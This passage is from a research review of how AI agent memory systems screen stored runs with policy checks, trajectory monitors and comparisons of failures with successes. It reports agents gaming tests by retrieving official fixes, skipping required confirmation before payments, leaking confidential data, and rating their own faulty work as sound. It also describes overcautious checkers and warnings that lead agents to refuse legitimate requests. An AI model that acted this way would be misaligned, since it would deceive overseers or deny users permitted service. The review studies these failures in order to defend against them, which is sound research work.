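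A categorical gate has the opposite problem if every rule carries a veto. With AgentPex's rules, it would have kept only ten of Claude's 58 successful runs, and with Huang's full set it could have kept at most four of 456. A sensible compromise would give a veto only to rules about matters such as money, identity and consent, and would ignore most faults of style or penalize them lightly. *Governance at the Boundary* already records a severity for each rule, which would make this easy to set up, though someone who understands the business would still have to choose the severities.

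### False rejections

Even a rule that should be able to veto a run can reject good runs if its wording or code is too broad. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, applied coded policies to agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. The checker found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs, but in 26 of those 71, the forbidden call was the action the user had requested. For example, one rule blocked payments to recipients who were neither named by the user nor in the account's history, but one banking task required such a payment.

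These mistakes can remove a whole type of action from the examples an agent learns from. The banking runs that passed the checker contained no legitimate use of the payment tool. After Yu trained a model to prefer compliant runs to violating ones, its permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The experiment tested training rather than memory, but a skill library with no payment examples could leave a similar gap. Yu recommends replaying ordinary runs through the checker before using it, to see whether it refuses anything users asked for.

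Some rules have more than one reasonable reading. For example, an airline policy may require confirmation before a change but leave unclear whether one "yes" can cover two. Yu required a separate confirmation for each change and notes that violation rates are lower if one confirmation can cover several.

A language model used as a judge needs an instruction for doubtful cases. One prompt in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, tells the judge to lean towards "unsafe", on the grounds that missing a real risk is worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable for common tasks, where another clean run will soon be available, but it could leave a library with no examples of rare tasks.

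### Faults that no written rule covers

Policy checks can't test for a rule that nobody has written. The programming agents that passed by finding the official fix broke an expectation that few projects write down, and AgentPex would return an empty list for it. The shop's refund procedure likewise has no rule against pressuring a customer into keeping an unwanted item. People usually understand such norms without being told, so policies often omit them until something goes wrong.

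An agent can also follow every rule while reasoning badly. Run C passes all four refund tests despite its faulty arithmetic. Huang describes a real run with a similar fault. The agent checked a customer's data use twice, found that 8.7 of 15 GB had been used and told the customer there was plenty left. It then sold them another gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no rule, because it had checked the usage and the price and stayed under the 2 GB limit.

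Huang caught this run with an extra test that required the agent to check that the data was exhausted before topping it up. Another test required a healthy diagnostic before the agent said a fault was fixed. The two tests flagged 117 runs, including 71 that had passed the benchmark. Tests like these can catch some unsound decisions, but somebody has to think of each test in advance.

A well-chosen rule can make an agent record some of its reasoning in the log. The τ²-bench policy requires agents to use a calculator tool, and AgentPex flagged 11 cases in which Claude did the arithmetic in its reply instead. If the shop had a similar rule, the agent in run C would have to enter 100 − 20 + 10 into the calculator, and a test could compare that with the correct calculation.

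### Step checks as a gate on memory

No study found so far has decided what enters an agent's memory by checking each step against a written policy, then compared the agent's later behaviour with that of an agent whose memories were admitted on outcome alone. In the nearest example, *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated household robot. They turned general safety principles into coded rules, such as keeping flammable objects away from heat. A vision model tracked the objects in the room, and code checked whether the robot had dealt with each hazard. The system stored the relevant steps as a success or a failure and used both to revise its skills.

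The robot safely completed 20.0% of 90 test tasks before learning from 60 other tasks, and 42.2% afterward. Its early skills had it turn off a tap before filling a cup, while later ones had it fill the cup first. The main experiments did not test a robot that saved skills based on task success alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the safety checks.

Two related systems change memory without a written company policy. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updated an agent's memory, skills and permissions using a benchmark's own safety verdicts, and unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% to 18.0%. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a warning to each new memory instead of rejecting risky experiences, and later agents read the memory and its warning together.

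In the closest controlled comparison, Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own successful runs. One copy was trained on all the successes, and others only on those with no violations. The tasks included planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. On new tasks, 37.2% of runs contained a violation before training, 30.8% after training on all successes, and 28.8% after training only on those without violations. The two-point difference between the trained versions could easily be chance, since Yu trained the unfiltered version only once and the results for the filtered version varied by about as much. When Yu also used the violating runs as examples of what to avoid, the rate fell to 10.3%, partly because the model stopped using some tools.

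The filter had little to remove because only 71 of the 570 successes contained a violation. It might matter more in services like those Cao and colleagues simulated, where corrupt successes were much more common.

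## What does a separate monitor reading the whole trajectory add?

The refund tests miss run C's faulty arithmetic, but anyone who read the whole run would probably notice it. In a trajectory audit, a monitor, usually a language model, reads the whole run, so nobody has to write a rule for each fault in advance. The monitor's verdict is much less useful if the monitor is the same agent that did the work.

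### Why an agent is a poor judge of its own run

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, showed ten models the same actions either in a new conversation, as material supplied by the user, or as something the model had done earlier in the same conversation. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous step.

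The bias was strongest for bad work. When models rated code patches in a fresh context, they rated the patch that passed the tests above the one that failed in about 99% of pairs. That share fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response, mainly because failing patches got higher ratings. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably help.

The bias depended mainly on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. A fresh context therefore removes much of the bias, even if the same model does the judging. The bias was also strongest for actions the model had just produced, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on prepared examples may think it more reliable than it is.

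An agent that misjudges its own run can turn the mistake into a lesson. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this the "Self-Confirmation Trap". In their example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the airline doesn't accept for changes. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Human annotators reviewed lessons from retail tasks on which at least one run had failed. Of the lessons an agent had written about its own single run, 22% endorsed an error in this way.

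### Four kinds of separation

A monitor can be separate from the agent in its context, its role, its model or its information. A fresh context deals with the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. A separate role means a separate call with instructions to look for faults, and a different model may have different blind spots. The monitor could also use different information, such as a payment record that the agent didn't write.

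Assigning a model to monitor works only if the model is capable of monitoring. The 14-billion-parameter model that Mohammadi told to check each step caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms, but it was much worse at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same instructions flagged every clean run.

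*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in outside systems rather than the transcript in which the agent describes its work. This would help catch a false claim that a refund had gone through, but it wouldn't help with run C, where the payment record is correct.

### How Hippo learns from flukes

Hippo, the system Song and colleagues published in October 2026, has separate roles but uses one model for all of them. It learns from each task in four steps:

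1. The agent attempts the task eight times, with the same memory each time and no contact between attempts.
2. A judge labels each attempt a failure, a genuine success or a fluke, Hippo's term for an unsound success. Failures and flukes both count as a "surprise". The judge explains what went wrong in each, and a further call writes a short reflection.
3. The model compares the eight attempts and writes one lesson. It sees the full trajectory of every genuine success, but only the explanation and reflection for the other attempts.
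4. The model compares the lesson with similar ones already in memory. It can discard a duplicate, spell out when each lesson applies, or replace an old entry.

If all eight attempts are genuine successes, Hippo saves nothing. A fluke can still contribute to memory, but as a warning instead of an example. If run C were among the eight, the judge could point out the wrong fee, and the lesson saved for later agents might be to deduct 10% and leave out shipping.

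Run B would be harder to catch because its arithmetic is right, and the judge checks whether the reasoning and evidence support the result, not whether the agent had permission to act. A judge that wasn't given the confirmation rule could easily approve the run. The judge also treats a success as genuine when the evidence is unclear.

Song and colleagues tested Hippo on WebArena and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Each score is the average over eight attempts per task.

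| Model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, Hippo | SWE-bench Verified, no memory | SWE-bench Verified, Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 76.5% |

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank stayed within two points of the no-memory scores in every comparison.

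The SWE-bench results are better evidence than the WebArena results of how Hippo might do in a live service. On SWE-bench, the judge saw neither the test results nor the correct patch, and Hippo still gained seven to eight points. On WebArena, the judge saw the official result and the correct answer, and parts of that answer could reach the lesson through the judge's explanations. The two rival systems had the same information.

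### How much the judge contributes

To measure the judge's contribution, Song and colleagues replaced it with plain success and failure labels on WebArena. Success rates fell by 8.5 points on the map site, 3.5 each on the shopping site and GitLab, and 1.8 each on Reddit and the shop administration site. Weighted by the number of tasks on each site, the average loss is about 3.6 points, less than half of Hippo's 8.7-point gain. The change also removed the judge's explanations of ordinary failures, so the loss reflects more than the value of spotting flukes.

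How Hippo writes and updates lessons matters at least as much. A version that summarised each attempt separately and never revised its memory scored 61.3%, which is worse than no memory. Comparing the attempts before writing a lesson raised this to 70.1%. Full Hippo, which can also delete and replace old lessons, reached 72.9%. Letting the model freely rewrite old entries brought the score down to 54.6%.

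Lessons helped most when they came from a mix of successful and failed attempts. Tasks gained an average of 55.8 points when the source attempts were evenly split, compared with 3.3 points when all of them had failed. However, only 24 tasks had an even split.

In one case, the comparison corrected for a flawed method that the judge had accepted. The task was to find the customer with the most completed orders, and some attempts got the right name from a report that counted orders of every status. Another attempt filtered for completed orders, and the resulting lesson for later agents was to do the same. On a related task about the second-highest number of completed orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with two of eight without memory.

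A simple check for an empty answer might have found many of the runs the judge caught. The judge flagged 412 of 7,937 successful WebArena runs as flukes, and in 345 of those 412 the agent had given no final answer.

Two people reviewed 200 successful runs, half of which the judge had flagged. Leaving out six flagged runs that were unclear, they agreed with the judge on 183 of 194. They confirmed 86 of the remaining 94 flags and found three flukes among the 100 runs the judge had cleared.

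Those three misses matter more than they seem to, because the judge cleared about 18 times as many runs as it flagged. If the error rates for each site held across all 7,937 runs, the judge would have caught about 370 flukes and missed about 190, a catch rate of roughly two-thirds. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three misses.

### The GitLab lesson

The unsupported lesson mentioned earlier came from an older version of Hippo. The original task, on GitLab, was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed. The correct answer was "N/A", because there were none. The system stored a lesson that advised agents to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, but gave no sound procedure for checking. An agent later answered "N/A" on every attempt at three related tasks, although the correct answers were the names of repositories.

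A later version stored a different lesson, which told the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at the same three tasks, and at a fourth.

Song and colleagues warn that two things changed at once, so the improvement may not be due to the judge. The later version kept flukes out of the successes it used for comparison, and it also stopped showing the correct answer to the model that wrote the lessons. The original lesson may have gone wrong mainly because the model that wrote it had been shown the answer, "N/A".

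### What happened over 400 tasks

Song and colleagues also ran the memory systems through a long sequence of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. At intervals, they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first, but both eventually did worse than no memory on both sets.

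| After 400 tasks | First 50 tasks | 50 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival memory system | 62% | 60% |
| Hippo, only adding lessons | 72% | 66% |
| Full Hippo | 86% | 82% |

By then, Hippo held 83 entries, Agent Workflow Memory 270 and ReasoningBank 665. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries may have crowded out useful old ones, and that agents may have kept retrieving misleading ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The middle row suggests that checking new entries isn't enough, since Hippo lost 14 to 16 points when it could no longer revise or delete old lessons.

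### Auditing the lesson instead of the run

A monitor can also check the lesson or skill the system is about to save. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (Xu and Wang, 2026) describes MemCryst, a system that groups at least three similar records and has a model write a skill from up to five of them. The same model then audits the skill in a fresh context, where the skill must pass at least 10 of 13 checks.

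Most of the checks concern how general the skill is and how well the evidence supports it. For example, the skill shouldn't contain names or numbers from a single episode. It should apply to most of the records in its group and deal with at least half of the failures described in them, and its stated scope shouldn't include other kinds of task.

Only the "workflow integrity" check comes close to testing whether the agent followed the required process. It fails a skill that silently skips a declared tool call or a required stage. But a skill can fail this check and two others and still enter the library. The auditor reads the skill and the selected records, so it may have to infer which stages are required. If all the records resembled run B, a skill that calculated the refund and paid it without confirmation would fit the evidence.

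In a simulated household, an agent with MemCryst succeeded on 63.2% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for a version without skills. The main experiments didn't remove the audit, so its contribution is unknown. Xu and Wang warn against treating task success as proof that an action was appropriate.

In Zhu and colleagues' Execute-Distill-Verify framework, two models each attempt a task twice, and a third model compares the four trajectories and proposes up to three lessons. The first two models then review the lessons separately, and a lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

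The reviewers' instructions require each lesson to be supported by the trajectories, be specific, change how an agent would act, and not repeat another lesson. Reviewers must also reject anything the written policy already covers. This avoids clutter, but it would exclude the lesson most needed in run B, which is to get confirmation before paying, because the shop's procedure already requires it.

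The reviewers see the policy, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as checking that lessons comply with it. The model that writes the lessons also ranks trajectories by compliance before accuracy. However, none of the framework's four tests explicitly requires that the procedure be permitted.

The joint review rejected 88% of the lessons that people had labelled incorrect and 18% of those labelled correct. This raised the share of correct lessons among those kept from 80% to 96.5%.

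Zhu and colleagues also measured how a bad lesson affects a later agent. They chose new retail tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, then ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Retrieved lesson | Repeated the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the error fairly often even without the lesson, so the lesson accounts for about 20 of the 50 points. These lessons came from tasks with at least one failed run, so they don't show how readily agents copy a corrupt success.

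The benefit for ordinary tasks was smaller. On retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 88.6% with the full framework and 87.1% without the review. It was also 87.1% with the best version that used a single model for every role. Success means completing the task, so these figures don't measure how often the agent followed the policy.

### How accurate are trajectory judges?

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 203 runs by agents that used skills. The judges saw the task, the trajectory, the skills and the files the agent produced, then decided whether the run had succeeded. Hidden tests supplied the correct verdicts, which were 47 successes and 156 failures.

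Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.478, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.560 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.586. The judges often accepted failed runs that looked plausible. An agent that could open and inspect the files still scored only 0.568 and accepted 105 of the 156 failures.

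The best judge was the same agent with a written inspection procedure, which Han and colleagues had refined using its mistakes on other tasks. It scored 0.634, but still accepted 71 of the failures and rejected 13 of the 47 successes.

These results may understate what a current monitor can do. Newer models might judge better, and Han and colleagues kept only tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which leaves out the easiest cases. The benchmark also doesn't directly measure how well judges find corrupt successes, because its labels are based on task success.

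Language-model judges seem to do better on narrow questions. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 instances from programming agents. Language models' labels matched theirs well for file reading, damage to the test environment and overuse of resources. The models had difficulty judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, a run passes the process check only if it satisfies coded rules and a language model approves it using a checklist for that task.

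### What monitors add to tests in coding

Tests of an agent's code normally check only the final state of the project, so they can't show whether the agent worked out a fix or looked it up. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one set of training runs in which agents that retrieved a finished solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Rewarding agents only for passing tests would therefore encourage them to look up solutions.

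The team trained a coding model with and without a monitor that read each run's commands, edits and network access. Training penalised runs that matched a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. An AI reviewer regularly inspected new runs and added any new tricks to the list. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
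|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained with the monitor did worse on the tests than the one trained without it, but about 1% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut, compared with about 42% of the other model's. An outcome-only gate would have saved the flagged passes along with the rest. The monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so a shortcut it missed would have raised the score. The experiment changed how the model was trained, and a gate on memory might affect later runs differently.

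### How far a monitor could clean up a memory

In the GPT-5 retail runs that Cao and colleagues examined, 79 of every 100 attempts succeeded, and 21 of those 79 were corrupt. We assume, without having measured either rate, that a monitor rejects 80% of corrupt successes and 5% of clean ones.

- Corrupt entries saved: 21 × 0.20 = 4.2
- Clean entries saved: 58 × 0.95 = 55.1
- Corrupt share of the memory: 4.2 / (4.2 + 55.1) ≈ 7%

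The monitor cuts the share of corrupt entries from 27% to about 7%, but it also rejects about three clean ones. More generally, a monitor that rejects a fraction d of corrupt entries and a fraction f of clean ones multiplies the ratio of corrupt to clean entries by (1 − d) / (1 − f).

The result depends heavily on these rates. The table applies rates from two of the studies above to the same 79 successes. Neither study measured how well judges detect corrupt successes, so the last two rows are only illustrations.

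| Monitor | Corrupt entries rejected | Clean entries rejected | Corrupt share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Assumed rates | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| Hippo's judge, rough estimate for flukes | 66% | 1% | 11% |
| Best judge in SkillTV-Bench, for failed tasks | 54% | 28% | 19% |

The share of saved entries that are corrupt also depends on how many successes were corrupt before screening. Mistral's airline runs had 31 corrupt successes for every nine clean ones, so even with the assumed rates, about 42% of the saved entries would be corrupt.

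A second monitor helps only if it catches things the first one misses. With the same assumed rates, it would cut the 7% to under 2% if its errors were independent of the first monitor's, but it would remove nothing more if it missed exactly the same cases.

Zhu and colleagues' two reviewers made nearly independent errors. One let through 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other 32%. If their errors had been independent, about 13% would have passed both, and 12% did. However, the paper doesn't give the number of lessons, and different models don't always complement each other so well. Han and colleagues' majority vote of three models scored 0.576, slightly below the best of the three. Mohammadi's majority vote over three verdicts from one model also brought no measurable gain.

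Even a mediocre monitor might stop a rare fault from spreading. In Hu and colleagues' formula, a fault spreads if the ratio kθ/u is above 1, and a monitor multiplies that ratio by (1 − d) / (1 − f). In the earlier example with a ratio of 1.25, the assumed monitor would lower it to about 0.26 and the best judge in SkillTV-Bench to about 0.79, so the fault would die out in both cases. This assumes the monitor catches the same share of faults in every generation. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the comments that justified cheating became more persuasive as agents copied them, so a monitor that reads those comments might catch fewer faults over time.

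## What is gained by saving failures and comparing them with successes?

When an outcome-only gate discards refund run D, later agents can't learn from the forgotten restocking fee. Comparing failed attempts with successful ones preserves such lessons as contrastive insights. Hippo compares eight attempts at each task, but the method predates it.

### How ExpeL writes its lessons

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ExpeL*, built an agent that practises on a set of training tasks and then gets one attempt at each test task. It works in three stages:

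1. The agent attempts a training task. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection in its context, up to a fixed number of retries. Once it succeeds, it moves on to the next task. Every attempt goes into a pool with its outcome.
2. GPT-4 compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and edits a shared list of insights. It also reads groups of successes from different tasks and looks for habits they have in common.
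3. For each test task, the agent receives the whole list of insights, along with the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

GPT-4 edits the list of insights with four operations. ADD creates an insight with an importance count of two. UPVOTE endorses an existing insight and EDIT rewrites one, and each raises the count by one. DOWNVOTE lowers the count by one, and the system deletes an insight when its count reaches zero. Zhao, Huang and colleagues added the count because even a successful trajectory can be a poor example and produce a misleading insight.

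### ExpeL's results, then and now

The original agent used GPT-3.5. The baseline was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting and has no memory of earlier tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, and ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores.

| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 28% | 40% |
| ExpeL, insights only | 36% | 50% |
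| ExpeL, successful examples only | 31% | 55% |
| ExpeL, both | 39% | 59% |

On HotpotQA, success fell to 32% when people wrote the insights after studying the agent's mistakes, or when GPT-3.5 wrote them instead of GPT-4. It fell to 29% when GPT-4 was also given the agent's reflections, possibly because some contained invented details. The agent also did worse without retries during training, but this is only indirect evidence that comparing failures with successes helps, because an agent without retries also collects fewer successes.

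One of the HotpotQA insights was an instruction to consider that the answer might already be in what the agent had read. The agent then tended to give its most probable answer where it would previously have answered "Unknown". The benchmark checks only the final answer, so this insight could have raised the score partly by encouraging guesses.

Newer models don't always benefit from ExpeL. In 2026, Xu and Wang tested it on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, and it succeeded on 44.8% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for ReAct. They scored every task in a sequence that began with an empty memory, so the result includes early tasks, when ExpeL had little in memory. ExpeL still beat ReAct on eight of their ten benchmarks. On RULER, which tests how well models read long documents, it raised the score from 41.3% to 71.3%.

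Wang and colleagues tested three other models on ALFWorld and compared ExpeL with a memory that simply retrieves past trajectories.

| Model | ReAct, no memory | ExpeL | Trajectories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 7.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

Across the two studies, ExpeL hurt the two models that did worst without memory and helped the two that did best. Weak models may write poor insights or apply them badly, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Even for the stronger models, ExpeL did only slightly better than plain trajectories.

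### Why ExpeL would copy refund run B

ExpeL labels attempts by outcome and retrieves only successful ones as examples. Suppose the agent's first attempt at the refund is run D and its second is run B, which pays the correct $90 without asking the customer to confirm. B counts as a success, so the agent moves on without trying a compliant run like A, and B is the only example ExpeL can retrieve from this task.

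The comparison could also produce a bad insight, depending on which success the model compares with D.

| Pair | Main difference | What the model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| D and A | A deducts the fee | Deduct the 10% fee |
| D and B | B deducts the fee and skips confirmation | Deduct the fee, and perhaps skip confirmation |
| D and C | C deducts 20% and adds back the shipping | Use C's faulty calculation |
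| A and B | B skips confirmation | Nothing, because both count as successes |

A capable model would probably infer that the fee explains the difference between D and B, especially if it had access to the refund policy. The outcome labels wouldn't help, though, because they mark B as better than D without showing that B left out something the shop requires.

Voting doesn't solve this problem because the voting model reads more attempts with the same kind of label. If most successful refunds skip confirmation, the model may treat skipping it as good practice.

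Comparing successes with failures can reveal which steps distinguish them, but not which steps the agent was allowed to take. The shop's payment tool pays whether or not a confirmation is recorded, so comparing more attempts by outcome wouldn't show that confirmation is required. If the tool blocked payments without a recorded confirmation, runs like B would fail and the comparison could reveal the rule.

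If a step-level check first labelled B a failure, the model could compare B with A and see that the only difference is the missing confirmation. The agent could then save the lesson that later agents need.

### Separate lessons from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from failures without practice tasks or an answer key. The system's language model judges whether a run succeeded, then extracts useful strategies from a success, or pitfalls and preventive advice from a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The system adds every new lesson to memory without checking it against existing ones. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

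Ouyang and colleagues tested the value of failures by running three memory systems on WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each system once with memories from successful runs only and once with memories from failed runs as well. One of the systems, Synapse, stores trajectories. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks.

| Memory system | Successes only | Successes and failures |
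|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Agent Workflow Memory may have done worse with failed runs included because it turns each run into a procedure to follow, and a procedure from a failed run is often wrong. ReasoningBank gained 3.2 points from including them, but the test had fewer than 190 tasks, so the gain is only about six more successes. Most of ReasoningBank's improvement over no memory came from successful runs.

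The basic version of ReasoningBank draws lessons from each run separately, without comparing failures with successes. In another version, the agent attempts each task five times and a model compares the attempts before writing lessons. Scored on the best of the five attempts, this version succeeded on 55.1% of the shopping tasks, compared with 52.4% when the model drew lessons from each attempt separately, a difference of about five tasks. In Song and colleagues' later tests with newer models, the basic version made little difference.

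### Good and bad steps in the same run

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) looks for successes and failures within each run. Its system, DualPM, has a model read every finished run and draft up to two lessons about steps worth repeating and two about steps worth avoiding. The system doesn't give the model the correct answer. After every 20 tasks, it merges the drafts into two lists of at most ten lessons each and gives these lists to the agent for the next 20 tasks.

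The main experiment used GPT-5.5 on 720 tasks under each of four conditions. The agent had to search for suitable tools in a large collection, call them correctly and combine the results.

| Memory | Required tools found | Precision of tool calls | Average turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
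| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it work faster and make fewer bad tool calls. In one task, a user wanted a fact about the number 42, links to resources on diversity and an example sentence with the word "excellent". The agent without memory ran a single broad search, found only a dictionary and invented plausible links. The agent with both kinds of lessons searched separately for each item and found tools for all three.

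All three kinds of memory improved answers compared with no memory. Adding failure lessons to success lessons raised the share of correct answers by only one point, which could easily be chance.

DualPM is better suited than ExpeL to finding corrupt successes because it can draw a warning from a successful run. Its instructions also include a section where the operator defines good and bad steps. A shop could list a refund without confirmation as a bad step, and run B would then produce a warning. The experiment measured tool use and correct answers, so it doesn't show how well this would work for a company policy.

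### Sound steps in failed runs

A system that learns from failures also has to avoid blaming the wrong step. In run D, the agent correctly authenticated the customer, checked eligibility and obtained confirmation. If a model treated everything in D as a mistake, it might tell later agents to stop asking for confirmation.

*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem during agent training. It compares two attempts that share a history but end differently, and finds the first point where they diverge. It groups similar decisions from recent failures, then drops any group that also matches a pattern found in successes. Training penalises the remaining patterns more heavily. This changes the agent's weights, and the finished agent doesn't retrieve anything from this memory.

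In AppWorld's simulated apps, agents often looked up how a contacts tool worked before using it. Some of these runs failed, but for reasons unrelated to the lookup. One agent rejected requests while still paging through the list and missed one of the 14. Another had to like every transaction that involved a sibling, but checked only the senders and found two of the eight. Agents also looked up the tool in successful runs, so the method didn't add a penalty for it.

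Dropping these shared patterns raised success by 5.2 points on ordinary AppWorld tasks and 3.0 points on harder ones. When Yang and colleagues applied the same extra penalties at random places in the failed runs, success was 8.6 and 5.7 points lower than with the full method. Each version was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

This filter would be harmful if an agent broke rules that its tools didn't enforce. If many successful refunds skipped confirmation, for example, the filter would treat the omission as normal. It works better when tools enforce the rules. For example, it kept a pattern in which agents requested a phone's alarms without an access token, which the phone rejected. Yang and colleagues note that the patterns it keeps are not proven to be errors.

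### Which failures are worth keeping?

Some failures have little to do with how the agent worked. An agent can't learn how to diagnose a patient from a run that ended because a server crashed, for example. *Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SkeMex, a medical agent with a gate that screens runs before a model turns them into skills. The gate removes infrastructure errors, mechanical repetition and trivial successes. It keeps runs with meaningful reasoning over several steps and informative failures that occurred even though the agent had retrieved skills. It is also meant to keep a balance of successes and failures.

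Runs then compete for space in a buffer according to this score:

v = (α log(1 + n) + βs) / (1 + c)

Here n is the number of reasoning steps, s is 1 if the agent retrieved skills and 0 if not, and c reflects how many runs come from the same clinical category. α and β are the weights on length and skill use. If both are 1, a 15-step run that used skills, from a category with three runs already in the buffer, scores (log 16 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.94. A seven-step run without skills, from a category with no runs in the buffer, scores log 8 ≈ 2.08 and takes priority.

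A model then decides whether to create a skill, revise an existing one or write nothing. A new skill must differ from existing ones, have clear conditions for use and include concrete clinical steps. SkeMex later adjusts each skill's utility score by comparing the results of runs that used it with the average for that kind of case.

This is a reasonable way to avoid filling memory with near-identical easy cases. However, neither the score nor the checks on new skills directly test whether a successful diagnosis rested on sound reasoning. A long run that reached the right diagnosis by luck could score well. The gate might also discard an ordinary, compliant refund like run A as a trivial success, even though it would help an agent learn the shop's rules.

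### Why a saved failure may not prevent the next one

A record of a failure helps only if it identifies the cause. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on long visual puzzles and, when they reached a dead end, let them retry with different kinds of memory. None of the 126 retries completed the level. The agents often chose a different first move, but 79% of retries ended in the same dead end. Agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents without the history.

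The agents' own summaries suggest why. In all 24, the agent blamed problems such as a click that hadn't registered or something it hadn't seen. The agents never recognised that the puzzle had run out of free holes, and in 15 summaries they recommended resuming the failed plan on the next attempt.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) found similar repetition in a system that adds lessons after failures. The agent failed 142 of 500 tasks in one run, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. The study measured resemblance by comparing descriptions of the errors and their causes. It had no matching run that saved no lessons, so it is unclear how many other failures the lessons prevented.

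A bad lesson can also return after the system deletes it, because a model may derive it again from runs that the lesson influenced. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They instead store trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either uses past records directly or has a model write advice from them. The advice can describe actions or plans from successful runs, or give warnings based on up to five failures and one success for contrast. The system usually chooses the approach that has worked best on similar tasks, but sometimes tries the others. It discards any advice after the task.

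| Model and benchmark | Lessons saved | Lessons discarded after use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding lessons helped in all four comparisons, though much more with Llama than with Qwen. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen with only one kind of advice at a time. Plans based on successes did best on ALFWorld, and action patterns from successes did best on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Warnings from failures did not do best on either benchmark. They can also make an agent too cautious, since a store of past refusals may lead it to refuse legitimate requests.

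Discarding lessons doesn't remove faulty runs from memory. If the system stored run B as a success, it could still retrieve B and write new advice based on it.

### Do agents use the lessons?

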